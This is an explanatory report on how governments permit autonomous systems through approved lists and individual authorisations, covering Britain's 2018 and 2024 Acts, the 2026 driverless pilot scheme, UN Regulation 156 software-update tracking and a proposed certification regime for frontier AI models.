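# Approved Lists and Individual Authorisation for Deploying Autonomous Systems

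## Approved lists, individual authorisations and mixtures of the two

Approved lists and individual authorisations are the two main ways governments permit the deployment of autonomous systems such as self-driving vehicles, drones, diagnostic software and general-purpose AI models. An approved list is a published list of products, or types of product, that people may deploy or buy because they are listed. An individual authorisation is a decision on one applicant's system, usually for stated uses and subject to conditions, which are duties or limits attached to the authorisation. If the holder breaches a condition, the regulator can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Most schemes combine the two approaches. For example, a regulator may spend months assessing one company's product and then add it to a published list, which any buyer can rely on without dealing with the regulator.

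Regulators worked out most of these arrangements for products that stay the same after sale, but a developer can update the software on every machine in service overnight. The machines may then do things that nobody tested when the regulator approved them. Whether the regulator learns of the update, and what new evidence the developer must supply, depends on how the scheme is designed, and calling it a "list" or an "authorisation" reveals little about that.

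### Permission by category and permission by case

Administrative lawyers have studied the same choice in other fields, mostly environmental ones. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, place permits on a spectrum between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it. General permits are closer to exemption. The agency defines a category of activity in advance, and anyone whose activity fits may go ahead unless the agency objects. Specific permits are closer to prohibition, because the activity stays unlawful until the agency has studied an applicant's plans and agreed to them. The agency does most of its analysis for a general permit before anyone uses it, whereas for specific permits it sets up a procedure and then analyses each application separately.

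*Adoption of Recommendations* (2015), the Administrative Conference of the United States' advice to federal agencies on their procedures, defines a permit as any discretionary grant of permission, reviewable by a court, to do what a statute would otherwise forbid. The definition applies whether the agency calls the decision a licence or a "conditional exemption". Strictly, an exemption takes an activity or product out of a requirement altogether, while a waiver releases a named applicant from a particular rule, often for a limited time and with conditions. US vehicle regulators nonetheless use "exemption" for relief they grant to an individual manufacturer that applies for it.

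The Conference advises agencies to lean towards general permits when an activity's effects are small and vary little from case to case, and towards specific permits when the effects are large or variable, the terms need tailoring, or the agency needs detailed information. It suggests a hybrid when these factors conflict. Autonomous systems are a natural candidate for a hybrid because every copy of a software version is identical, which favours a single decision for all of them, but the same copy may perform well in a dry suburb and badly in a snowbound city centre. The Conference's factors cover variation between instances of an activity but not changes to a single product over time, such as software updates.

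Biber and Ruhl point out that much of the expense of getting a permit is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small firms, and that renewal is easier for a company that has already been through the process. If every update needs its own case-by-case review, a developer that updates monthly pays part of that expense every month.

An approved list is hard to place on this spectrum because it looks like a specific permit to the maker and a general one to the buyer or operator. The maker usually has to apply and supply evidence before the regulator adds a product.

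### What a published list does in law

A published list can grant permission, record it, or withdraw it. The easiest way to tell which a list does is to check what happens to a product that is not on it.

If a list itself grants permission, a product that is not on it may not be deployed. In its *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* rules, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a person to fly a drone as one with standard built-in identification only if the drone's serial number is on a declaration the agency has accepted, or if the drone has a separate design or production approval.

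An informational list has no legal effect of its own, and a product's absence from it does not show that the product is unauthorised. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of AI devices but authorises each device separately. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* presents the list as a way to identify devices that already have authorisation. When the FDA added 171 devices in one update, it cautioned that the list was not exhaustive. A hospital that chose devices only from the list would miss lawful products and learn little about which uses the agency had reviewed.

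An exclusion list, which names products that are barred, can be combined with an approved list and individual authorisations. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, keeps a Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. New models of such equipment cannot get the approval they need for import or sale. In 2025 the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. The FCC (2026) then exempted, until 1 January 2028, drones on the Blue UAS Cleared List, a US defence department list of vetted models. Makers of other drones on the Covered List can apply for individual Conditional Approvals, and the FCC announced the first batch in March 2026.

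Some lists have other legal effects. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, ministers list vehicles that may already lawfully drive themselves, and listing makes insurers liable for accidents the vehicles cause. Under Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an authorisation takes effect only when the minister enters it in the public register, so the register is more than a record of individual decisions.

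### Five points on which schemes differ

Approval schemes differ in what a single approval covers, who checks the evidence, whether approval comes with conditions, what happens after a change, and how approval ends. A scheme can be strict on one of these and lax on another.

The unit of approval is what the approval covers, which may be a model name, a software version, an operator, or a use in a particular place. In type approval, the unit is a representative design, and the approval covers every product built to it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a public authority certifies a type of vehicle, and the manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each vehicle it builds. The same law provides for individual vehicle approval, in which the authority certifies a single vehicle. A broad unit saves work, but it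 allows more changes without another review.

The regulator may check the evidence itself, send the product to a laboratory it has designated, or rely on the maker. A declaration of compliance is a maker's formal statement that its product meets a standard, which the regulator may accept without testing. *Declaration of compliance*, a section of the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires makers of drones flown over people to state which accepted method they used to show compliance. They must also let the aviation regulator inspect their facilities and witness tests on request, and the possibility of inspection gives the regulator its leverage.

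Rules also differ in what the checker examines. Some set tests that a product passes or fails. Others call for a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The new United Nations rules on automated driving require a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must show through claims, arguments and evidence that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to a summary of the negotiations on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. In-service monitoring means collecting and reporting data on how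 a system performs after deployment.

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum approved the rules in June 2026. The regulation that governs type approval is still formally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified member states of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A safety case suits systems that no fixed test can cover. It is harder to review than a test score because the reviewer has to judge whether the argument holds, and an update can make one premise false while the document still reads well.

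Conditions often describe the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a system is meant to work, which vehicle regulators call its operational design domain. Under Britain's 2024 Act, each authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Other conditions apply to the company, such as requirements to report accidents or share data. A bare entry on a list has no obvious place for such conditions, so a regulator that relies on a list has to put them in the standard behind it or in a separate rule on use.

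When a system or its use changes, the rules may require nothing, a report or a new decision. Many require a report or a new decision only if the update or new use is large enough to count as a material change, and in practice the developer is usually the first to judge whether an update qualifies. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the US regulator evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely the same, so later changes generally need new submissions. Since 2022 Congress has allowed an alternative, the change plan (in US terms, a predetermined change control plan), which is a set of future modifications, with their tests and limits, that the regulator approves in advance.

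Approval can end on a fixed date, as the drone exemption described above will, or the regulator can withdraw it. For example, the FAA accepted a declaration for one drone, the DJI Mavic Pro Platinum, in January 2023 and rescinded it with immediate effect that July (FAA, 2023). The unit of approval limits what can be withdrawn. If a regulator has approved only a model name and one software version turns out to be dangerous, it must either ground every machine with that name or find some other legal power to deal with that version.

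### One update under four schemes

An invented example shows how these choices work together. A company makes a pavement delivery robot called the Porter, and a city approves version 1.0 based on daytime tests. Six months later, the company releases version 1.1, which has retrained vision software and removes the lock that parked the robots at sunset. The wheels, cameras and name stay the same.

If the city keeps a list of model names, the Porter stays on it after the update. The company has no duty to tell anyone about the change, and the robots can lawfully run at night as soon as the update installs, although nobody outside the company has seen any evidence about night running. The city finds out when a resident complains, a robot hits somebody in the dark, or an official happens to see one running at night. With a separate duty to report accidents, the city would find out sooner, but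 still after the robots had started running at night.

If the city approves software versions, the entry on its list reads "Porter 1.0", and a robot running 1.1 has no permission to operate. The company therefore has to apply before it releases the update, so the city learns of the change and sees the evidence beforehand. But the company also has to apply for version 1.0.1, which corrects a spelling mistake in a menu, and for 1.0.2, which closes a security hole and should be released the same day. Officials cannot tell from a version number what changed, so they have to read each application to find the one that matters. The scheme also works only if the company changes the number whenever it changes the software, and if the city can check what the robots are running.

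Suppose instead that the city has given the company an individual authorisation limited to daylight. The company may install 1.1 without telling anyone, as long as the robots still stop at sunset. To run them at night, it has to ask the city to vary the condition, so the city learns of the new capability before anybody uses it. If the company goes ahead without asking, it clearly breaches the condition, and the city can suspend the authorisation once it finds out. But the retrained vision software also runs by day, and the daylight condition would not alert the city if the software had become worse at spotting a child behind a parked car. The city would need a further condition requiring the company to report material changes to the software, and a definition of "material" that covers this one.

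Under an approved change plan, the company describes night running in its original application, so the city knows about it before version 1.0 makes its first delivery. Suppose the plan permits night operation if the robot detects a pedestrian in dark clothing at 15 metres under weak street lighting in at least 1,990 of 2,000 trials, travels no faster than 4 km/h after dark, and performs no worse than before in the daytime tests. When version 1.1 meets these conditions, the company releases it, keeps the results, and gives the city or the robots' operators any information the plan requires. If the robot detects the pedestrian in only 1,980 trials, or the company also wants to operate in snow, the company needs a new decision from the city. The city gives up its chance to review the results before release, so its protection depends on the quality of the tests it agreed to before version 1.1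 existed.

### Where the four fields stand

Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time, are the hardest to place in these categories. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on the way the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft types, illustrates full approval more clearly than the reporting duties that some governments have adopted. A developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above a large computing threshold. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. A model that met them all would receive a deployment card stating the conditions under which the developer could lawfully deploy it. The difficulties that *Certified Safe* identifies include writing requirements complete enough to guarantee readiness,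 designing experiments that reliably show a model meets them, and catching developers who deploy models internally without permission. A frontier-model regulator would start with far fewer agreed test methods than aviation regulators, which have developed theirs over decades.

The table uses that proposal for frontier models, Britain's 2024 Act for vehicles, and US rules for medical devices and for drones flown over people.

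| | Vehicles | Drones | Medical devices | Frontier models (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of approval | One vehicle or a type, with named self-driving features | Make, model and serial numbers | One device for an intended use | One model above a computing threshold |
| Who checks the evidence | The transport minister | The maker declares, the regulator accepts | The regulator, before sale, for most AI devices | The regulator, using agreed experiments |
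| Conditions | Places and circumstances, plus any added case by case | Category of flight over people | Intended use, reporting of harm | Terms of the deployment card |
| After a change | The responsible company keeps the vehicle up to the legal test; the minister can vary the authorisation | The maker can file an amended declaration | New submission, unless a change plan covers it | Continuing safety and security measures |
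| How approval ends | The minister suspends or withdraws it | The regulator rescinds it, normally after giving the maker 30 days to respond | The regulator withdraws it | Deployment outside the card's terms is unlawful |

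## Britain's replacement of a vehicle list with conditional authorisation

Britain legislated for both approaches within six years. In 2018 Parliament required the transport minister to keep a list of vehicles that can lawfully drive themselves. In 2024 it passed a law to replace the list with individual authorisations that carry conditions. The new system is due to start in late 2027. Until then, a company that wants to run cars with no driver has to use a pilot scheme, which requires several permissions, including a place on the list.

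### The list in the 2018 Act

Section 1 of the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to publish and keep up to date a list of every motor vehicle that meets two criteria. The minister must believe the vehicle is designed or adapted to be able to drive itself safely in at least some circumstances, and it must be lawful to use the vehicle that way on British roads in at least some circumstances. A vehicle is driving itself if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it, so cruise control and lane-keeping systems that rely on a watchful driver do not qualify.

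The minister must list any vehicle that meets the criteria, and section 1 does not mention applications, evidence or conditions. An entry does not have to record the circumstances in which the vehicle can drive itself, so a car that could do so only in slow motorway traffic would qualify for the same entry as one that could cross a city at night.

The Act lets the minister identify vehicles by type, by details in their registration documents, or "in some other way". That last option is wide enough to cover a particular software version. However, the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), the web page set up to hold the list, describes a list that records only the model or variant, so a software update would leave the entry unchanged. Officials would use the list to help decide which individual vehicles to register as self-driving.

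Listing mainly affects insurance. If a listed and insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the resulting deaths, injuries and most property damage. The injured person does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anybody drove carelessly. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable, possibly the manufacturer. It does not have to pay for damage to the car itself, and it owes nothing to the person in charge if the accident was wholly due to that person's negligence in letting the car drive itself at the wrong time. Some vehicles, such as those of certain public bodies, are lawfully uninsured, and their owners are liable instead.

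The 2018 Act treats software changes as a matter between the insurer and its customer. A policy can exclude or limit cover for an insured person's own losses if they result directly from software alterations that the person made, or knew about, in breach of the policy. The same applies if the person failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical, meaning that the vehicle would be unsafe to use without it. The insurer still pays other victims, and can try to recover the money from the insured person. These provisions do not require manufacturers to tell the minister about their own updates.

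Removing a vehicle from the list would also be a clumsy way to deal with a dangerous update. The insurer's special liability applies only to listed vehicles, so if an owner let a delisted car drive itself, anyone it hurt would not have that protection. This problem had not arisen by early May 2026, because the page, published in April 2022, still showed no listed vehicles. It is not clear whether the department has added any since.

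### The Law Commissions' case for authorisation

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. In their joint report of January 2022, they recommended a new Act that would clearly distinguish features that assist a driver from those that replace one. A public body would authorise vehicles as self-driving, the minister would publish a safety standard for assessing them, and a regulator would keep checking them in use. While a vehicle was driving itself, the company behind the authorisation would be responsible for how it drove, rather than the person in the driving seat. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on the detailed rules, describes the 2024 Act as building on the Commissions' review.

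The 2018 list settled who pays after an accident, but not who answers to the authorities when a car drives itself through a red light. The minister decided whether to list a vehicle as a matter of opinion, with no published standard that developers could prepare for or critics could check the decision against. Once a vehicle was listed, the 2018 Act did not identify a company the minister could question, and the minister could restrict the vehicle only by removing it from the list.

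Parliament could have fixed some of these faults and kept the list, for instance by adding a safety standard and a reporting duty to section 1. But an entry that only names a vehicle cannot limit where the car may drive itself or place duties on the company that maintains it. If Parliament added a decision with terms and a holder to each entry, the list would become a record of authorisations, which is roughly what the 2024 Act creates.

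### The self-driving test and the safety principles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the minister authorise a vehicle only if it satisfies the self-driving test. The vehicle must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and must be able to do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The minister applies the test to particular places and circumstances, so a car that passes on a motorway can still fail in a town centre.

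A statement of safety principles is meant to settle what "acceptably safe" requires. The minister must write the principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that their use makes British roads safer overall. The second aim is harder to judge from one application, because it depends on how many vehicles are in use and what kind of driving they replace.

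Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until it takes effect. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects. The government can therefore raise the standard without a new Act, although the 2024 Act does not specify how a revision would affect vehicles that passed under the earlier standard.

The principles are still a draft. The government opened a consultation on them on 17 June 2026 and plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September. The draft contains ten principles, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). BIBA, the British Insurance Brokers' Association,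 groups them under vehicle control, hazard perception and reaction, traffic rules, interaction with other road users, and adaptability to road conditions. ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supports the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

Developers do not yet know what evidence an application will need. The 2025 call for evidence includes questions on this and on how far evidence from type approval can count towards authorisation. The Vehicle Certification Agency will handle both type approval and authorisation, but as separate decisions. Type approval covers technical safety and environmental standards for the vehicle as a product, while authorisation covers whether it can drive itself on British roads.

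### What an authorisation contains

An authorisation can cover identified vehicles or every vehicle of a described type. If the minister authorises a type, the description must be written so that the safety assessment applies equally to every vehicle within it. This could matter a great deal for software updates, because two cars from the same production line may drive differently if one runs last year's software. A description broad enough to cover both would be hard to reconcile with the rule. However, the Act does not expressly require a type description to mention software, so whether a description covers both versions will depend on how officials write it.

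The authorisation must also name the features that allow the vehicle to drive itself. For each one, it must specify how the feature is switched on and off, where and in what circumstances the vehicle satisfies the test, and whether the feature is "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge". A user-in-charge feature needs somebody in the vehicle who can take over. That person is not responsible for how the vehicle drives while the feature is engaged, but must stay awake, in the driving seat and fit to drive. With a no-user-in-charge feature, everyone on board can be a passenger, or the vehicle can be empty.

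One car might therefore have a user-in-charge feature for motorways and a no-user-in-charge feature for parking itself in a named car park. The 2018 list would have described it only as a car that can drive itself in at least some circumstances.

The minister can make regulations that set requirements for authorised vehicles in general, some to be met before authorisation and others for as long as it lasts. The minister can also attach conditions to an individual authorisation, covering anything the general requirements can. The call for evidence suggests requirements on a vehicle's ability to recognise the limits of its operating domain, such as bad weather or the wrong type of road, and on how it records and shares data.

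The Act itself sets some of the requirements for cars that can ask a person to take over. Regulations must aim to ensure that anyone who could lawfully be in charge, including a disabled person, can perceive the request. The car has to allow enough time for the handover, keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope safely if nobody responds.

### A company that stays responsible

Under the Act, every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which will usually be a company. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. It must be of good repute and financial standing, and competent to do the job. The department says the company should have enough money to update the vehicle's software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator, and pay any penalties, which shows that it expects the software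 to change.

For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Act allows for a second regulated body, a licensed operator that detects and deals with problems during the journey. A manufacturer could hold the authorisation while a taxi firm holds the operator's licence, or one company could hold both. Splitting the roles makes sense because even a car that drives well can strand its passengers if nobody is monitoring the fleet.

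Developers will hold most of the evidence about their vehicles, so the regulator depends on them to disclose it honestly. The minister can demand documents or interviews from the responsible company and can get a warrant to search its premises. A company commits an offence if it gives the minister false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it must provide, unless it took all reasonable precautions. An individual convicted of that offence can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures somebody. A senior manager who consents to the original offence is also guilty of it. These rules apply to applicants too, so they cover the evidence behind the first decision as well as later reports.

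### One traffic infraction can be enough

The minister can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the responsible company agrees. Without its agreement, the minister can generally act on any of three grounds:

- the vehicle or company has failed to meet an authorisation requirement;
- the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction;
- the vehicle no longer satisfies the self-driving test in all the places and circumstances that the authorisation covers.

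The second ground seems stricter than the test for authorisation, which accepts a low risk of infractions. A fleet that drives millions of miles will commit some, and under the Act the minister may act after a single one but does not have to. The minister can therefore restrict a vehicle after one serious mistake without first proving that it has become unsafe in general, which could take months of data. But companies cannot tell from the Act alone how many minor infractions the minister will tolerate.

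The minister can also suspend or temporarily vary an authorisation on suspicion alone while investigating whether a ground exists. This suits software because a faulty update can reach every car in a fleet before anyone knows the cause of the fault. The suspension must end when the investigation does, unless the minister needs more time to take further action. Companies have rights of appeal.

Variation is more precise because it lets the minister change one part of an authorisation and leave the rest alone. If a new version drives badly in heavy rain, for example, the minister can remove heavy rain from the authorised circumstances. The minister can only make a variation if the resulting authorisation is one that could be granted afresh, so a company that wants to add night driving to a daytime authorisation cannot do so on easier terms than if it applied for a new one.

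When a vehicle's authorisation is suspended, the person in the driving seat legally stops being a user-in-charge and may become responsible for the driving again without knowing it. The Act requires regulations that aim to prevent people from unknowingly using a vehicle outside its authorisation, and users can keep their immunity from driving offences if they could not reasonably have known about the change.

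### Why the register has legal force

Section 10 requires the minister to keep a public register of authorisations that names the responsible company for each one. An authorisation takes effect only when it is entered in the register, so a company cannot rely on a private letter of approval from the minister. Police officers, insurers and buyers can all check the register to see whether a vehicle has permission to drive itself and who is responsible for it.

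By contrast, a suspension, variation or withdrawal takes effect when the minister issues a notice to the company, or at a later time set in the notice, and the minister must then amend the register as soon as possible. This order is sensible for safety, since a clerical delay should not keep a dangerous car on the road. It also means that a vehicle missing from the register has no authorisation, but for a short time the register may list a vehicle whose authorisation the minister has already suspended, varied or withdrawn.

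The Act does not require a separate record of the software that each vehicle runs. The 2025 call for evidence includes a question on what else the register should contain, so this record could still be added. Without it, an outsider could learn that a type of car is authorised to drive itself on motorways, but not whether the software now in use is the version the minister assessed.

### The 2026 pilots scheme

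The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), guidance for applicants published on 31 March, lets companies run vehicles without a safety driver before authorisation begins. It combines older powers with the only major part of the 2024 Act that is in force. A separate code of practice covers trials with a safety driver who is ready to take over.

A company first needs a Vehicle Special Order, which exempts particular vehicles from legal requirements they cannot meet. The department expects driverless cars to break, for example, a 1986 regulation against leaving a motor vehicle unattended. The Vehicle Certification Agency issues the order on the minister's behalf, identifies each vehicle by its identification or registration number, and attaches safety and operating conditions tailored to the deployment.

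The minister then considers the vehicle for the 2018 list. A vehicle qualifies only if people may lawfully use it while it drives itself, which they could not do without the exemption order. Once the vehicle is listed, its owner can register it as self-driving and the special insurance rules apply. The order contains all the tailored terms, and the list entry adds only legal status.

For a passenger service, the company also needs an automated passenger services permit, which replaces the usual taxi, private hire or bus licensing. In England, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency grants the permit on the minister's behalf, but only if certain local bodies consent. For a taxi-like service, those are the taxi licensing authorities in every area where it will run. The agency also consults police forces, other emergency services and traffic authorities. A permit can last up to five years, according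 to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport published government response to consultation on automated passenger services*.

The vehicle also normally needs ordinary vehicle approval before it can be registered. The department warns that designs with no driver's seat or manual controls are unlikely to get it under the current rules. The scheme therefore favours adapted conventional cars over purpose-built pods, largely regardless of how well either drives.

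### What evidence the pilots require

An applicant has to show that its driving system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The main evidence is a safety case, which assessors review using the draft UN rules on automated driving. The applicant also needs a documented safety management system, protection against cyberattacks, data recording, secure software updates, and evidence that any simulations it relied on are fit for purpose.

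Officials assess the driving system in three parts. First, they audit the company's development and safety processes and check that it follows them. They then assess the safety case and the evidence behind its claims, including tests of particular driving scenarios. Finally, they run their own spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. These tests are meant to check the company's evidence, so the company still does most of the testing.

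The operator goes through a separate assessment, with a document review and then a site visit before deployment. It must show that it can detect faults during journeys, deal with passengers in trouble, maintain the vehicles and respond to emergencies. If staff help the cars remotely, they may only give advice, and the operator must show that the communications link is good enough and that there is a plan for when the link fails. Applicants can propose another assessment method if they explain why the standard one does not fit and how theirs is equivalent.

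Applicants for the permit must submit more documents, mostly about passengers. They include an operational plan, a deployment safety plan, proof of adequate funds, and arrangements for disabled people and for passengers at risk from others. A software update may invalidate the safety case, but it doesn't affect much of this evidence. For example, a plan for helping a wheelchair user out of a broken-down car stays valid when the company retrains its vision system.

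Local bodies and the national agencies may want different evidence. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) notes that operators base their safety claims on studies in US cities, and the committee was not convinced that the results would apply to London's more complex roads. It also heard from Jeff Tumlin, San Francisco's transport director when driverless passenger services arrived there, who questioned the claims themselves. The committee has no vote on permits, but Transport for London (TfL), which it scrutinises, must consent to them. TfL had not yet published its guidance on when it would consent.

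After launch, the special order requires companies to report the most urgent safety events within 24 hours and others within 30 days, and to send periodic reports at intervals set for each pilot. Reportable events include collisions and traffic infractions. Under the permit, companies must also report critical incidents within 24 hours, including near misses that could reasonably have led to a collision or serious injury. These reports can help officials spot a bad update that the company thought was harmless, but only after it has caused trouble on the road.

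### How the pilots treat software changes

Under the special order, companies must notify the Vehicle Certification Agency before making certain hardware and software modifications. The agency decides for each pilot which modifications require this notice, based on how substantial they are and how they might affect safety and security. It can also ask for periodic notice of lesser changes. Notification is a condition of the order, and a company that ignores it could lose the order.

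This spares companies a separate application for every trivial fix, but the wording of each condition determines which changes it covers. A condition on "changes to perception software" would be easy to apply but would cover many small fixes, while one on "changes that affect safety" would cover fewer but let the company judge first whether a change qualifies. The guidance also requires notice without setting a waiting period or requiring the agency's approval. Unless a particular order sets stricter conditions, the agency may know about an update in advance and still have little time to examine it.

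The permit instead requires its holder to give advance notice of any change that would have materially affected the decision to grant it, since such a change may require a variation. If the holder makes a change outside the permit's scope and conditions, the permit is no longer valid. A move into a new district would clearly count. A retrained driving model might count under the special order but not under the permit, because the permit is mainly about the service. A company with both must consider each update twice and may have to report it to two agencies.

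### What is in force, and what remains open

Part 5 of the 2024 Act, on passenger permits, came into force on 15 May 2026, except for section 84 and some of section 89, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* explains. The regulations on permits took effect the same day. According to the department's guidance, the Act's remaining provisions, including the authorisation system, are due to come into force in late 2027.

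London's first commercial service with self-driving cars did not use the new permit. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September in cars that TfL had licensed as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel, ready to intervene and legally responsible for the whole journey. As of 4 September, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. In October, the London Assembly committee reported that no fully driverless passenger service had launched anywhere in Europe, though several companies hoped to start one in London before the end of the year. There is therefore no record of how the agencies apply the rule on notifiable modifications.

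The permanent rule for updates is also undecided. In December 2025 the department opened its call for evidence on the rules that will put the 2024 Act into practice. In question 20, it asks how authorisation should deal with changes to software or functionality, and "when should reauthorisation be required". It explained that companies may want to widen a vehicle's operating domain, add features or install updates in response to experience on the road, and that the government needs a way to check that the vehicle still meets its terms.

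Under the Act, an authorisation names the vehicle's self-driving features and the places and circumstances in which each can operate, so a new feature or a wider domain needs at least a variation of the authorisation. The harder case is an update that changes how well the car drives but not its features or domain, like the retrained vision software on the hypothetical delivery robot. The Act makes the company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle still meets the test and lets the minister intervene if it does not. The Act does not itself require the company to announce the update beforehand.

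Requiring a new authorisation for every such update might force a company that found a dangerous fault to leave it in place while officials reviewed the repair, despite its duty to keep the car safe. But if no update needed a new authorisation, the minister's assessment could end up describing software that no car still runs. The pilots' case-by-case notices are one compromise, though they may suit a few small fleets better than millions of private cars from dozens of manufacturers.

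The call for evidence closed on 5 March 2026. The Department for Transport's page showed no government response in June, and none appears to have followed. TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched* reports that the government planned to consult again, on the drafted framework, in the second half of 2026 and to have regulations in place from the second half of 2027.

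## Type approval and the tracking of vehicle software versions

Britain has not decided when a software update should trigger a new authorisation. Vehicle type approval has had rules for this since January 2021, when United Nations Regulation 156 took effect. Under the regulation, an authority audits how a manufacturer handles updates instead of reviewing every one. The manufacturer decides which of its updates affect an approval, and the approved software gets an identification number that changes when the approval does.

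The European Union added Regulation 156 to its type-approval requirements through an amendment published on EUR-Lex. It phased the rule in over several years, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Since 7 July 2026, the rule has covered new complete vehicles whose manufacturers release updates after registration that affect approved characteristics.

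### Auditing the manufacturer

A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, meaning the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. Under *UN Regulation No. 156*, as given in Glama's online copy of the original 2021 text, the manufacturer sends an approval authority a description of the system and a signed declaration that it meets the rules. It must then show the authority, or a testing body the authority has appointed, that the procedures work. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check compliance at any time and withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer no longer meets the requirements.

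The procedures must let the manufacturer identify every version of the software in an approved system, along with checksums or similar data that would reveal an alteration. The manufacturer must also be able to determine which vehicles an update is for, whether it is compatible with their last known hardware and software, and which other systems depend on the part being changed. If a wireless update fails halfway, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or put itself into a safe state. The authority or testing body tests a vehicle of the type to verify that the documented measures are in place.

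A manufacturer could pass this audit and still release a bad update, since the audit covers its procedures and not the quality of each update. The certificate also gives the authority less leverage than it seems to, because the manufacturer's existing vehicle approvals remain valid if the certificate expires.

### A number for each regulated function

The identification number is the RXSWIN, or RX Software Identification Number, in which X stands for the number of a UN regulation. The testing company UL's guide *Software update management systems* gives steering as an example. Regulation 79 governs steering, so the number starts with "RX79", and the manufacturer adds its own reference for the version of the steering software. Each RXSWIN covers only the software that contributes to what one regulation controls. A car can therefore have several, and an update may change its steering number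 without changing its braking number.

An inspector can read a car's RXSWINs through its diagnostic port. If the manufacturer does not store them on the car, *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) requires it to declare the software versions to the authority and update the declaration whenever they change. In either case, the software on the car must be easy to identify through the port. The manufacturer also keeps a register of all the software covered by each RXSWIN, before and after every update.

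UL's guide recommends a unique RXSWIN for each software version, but the regulation requires the manufacturer to change the number only when a modification leads to an extension of the approval or to a new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN may therefore run different code. An inspector can use the number to identify which approval a car falls under, but needs the manufacturer's register to find out exactly what software it is running.

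Under the narrower rule, the authority does not have to read applications for trivial fixes, unlike the city in the delivery-robot example, but the manufacturer decides which fixes are trivial.

### Three updates to one car

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must assess its effects and record the result. It must check whether the update alters any parameter that defines an approved system or was part of the basis for its approval. It must also check whether the update adds, changes or enables a function that was absent or disabled when the authority approved the car, including whether entries in the approval documents need to change and whether the test results still cover the modified vehicle. The assessment must also cover whether the update affects other systems that the car needs to run safely, and whether the car can now do something it could not do when it was registered.

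Suppose a car has a lane-centring feature approved under the steering regulation, and the manufacturer has declared that it steers at up to 2 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Sideways acceleration on a bend is the square of the speed divided by the radius, so at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) the tightest bend the feature can follow has a radius of about 386 metres. An update raises the limit to 2.5 m/s², which reduces that radius to about 309 metres. The declared value is now out of date and the earlier tests only went up to the old limit, so the manufacturer has to take the change to the approval authority. A testing body tries the car on tighter bends. If the results are satisfactory, the authority extends the approval, and the manufacturer changes the RXSWIN and releases the update.

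A second update rearranges the music menu. The manufacturer records what the update is for, that it affects no approved system, that nobody sought approval for it, and that it passed the company's own checks. The steering number stays the same, and the authority learns of the update only if it asks. Someone still has to check that the new menu does not cover a warning light that another regulation requires.

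A third update retrains the camera software that finds lane markings. The limit is still 2 m/s² and every entry in the approval documents is still accurate, but it is debatable whether the old test results still apply to the car. The company's engineers may find that the new software is better on average and conclude that the results still apply. But the software might be worse at spotting faded markings in low sun, which the original tests may never have included. If the manufacturer decides that the update does not affect the approval, it can install the software on every car of that type without asking anyone, and the RXSWIN will not change. Otherwise, it has to wait for the authority.

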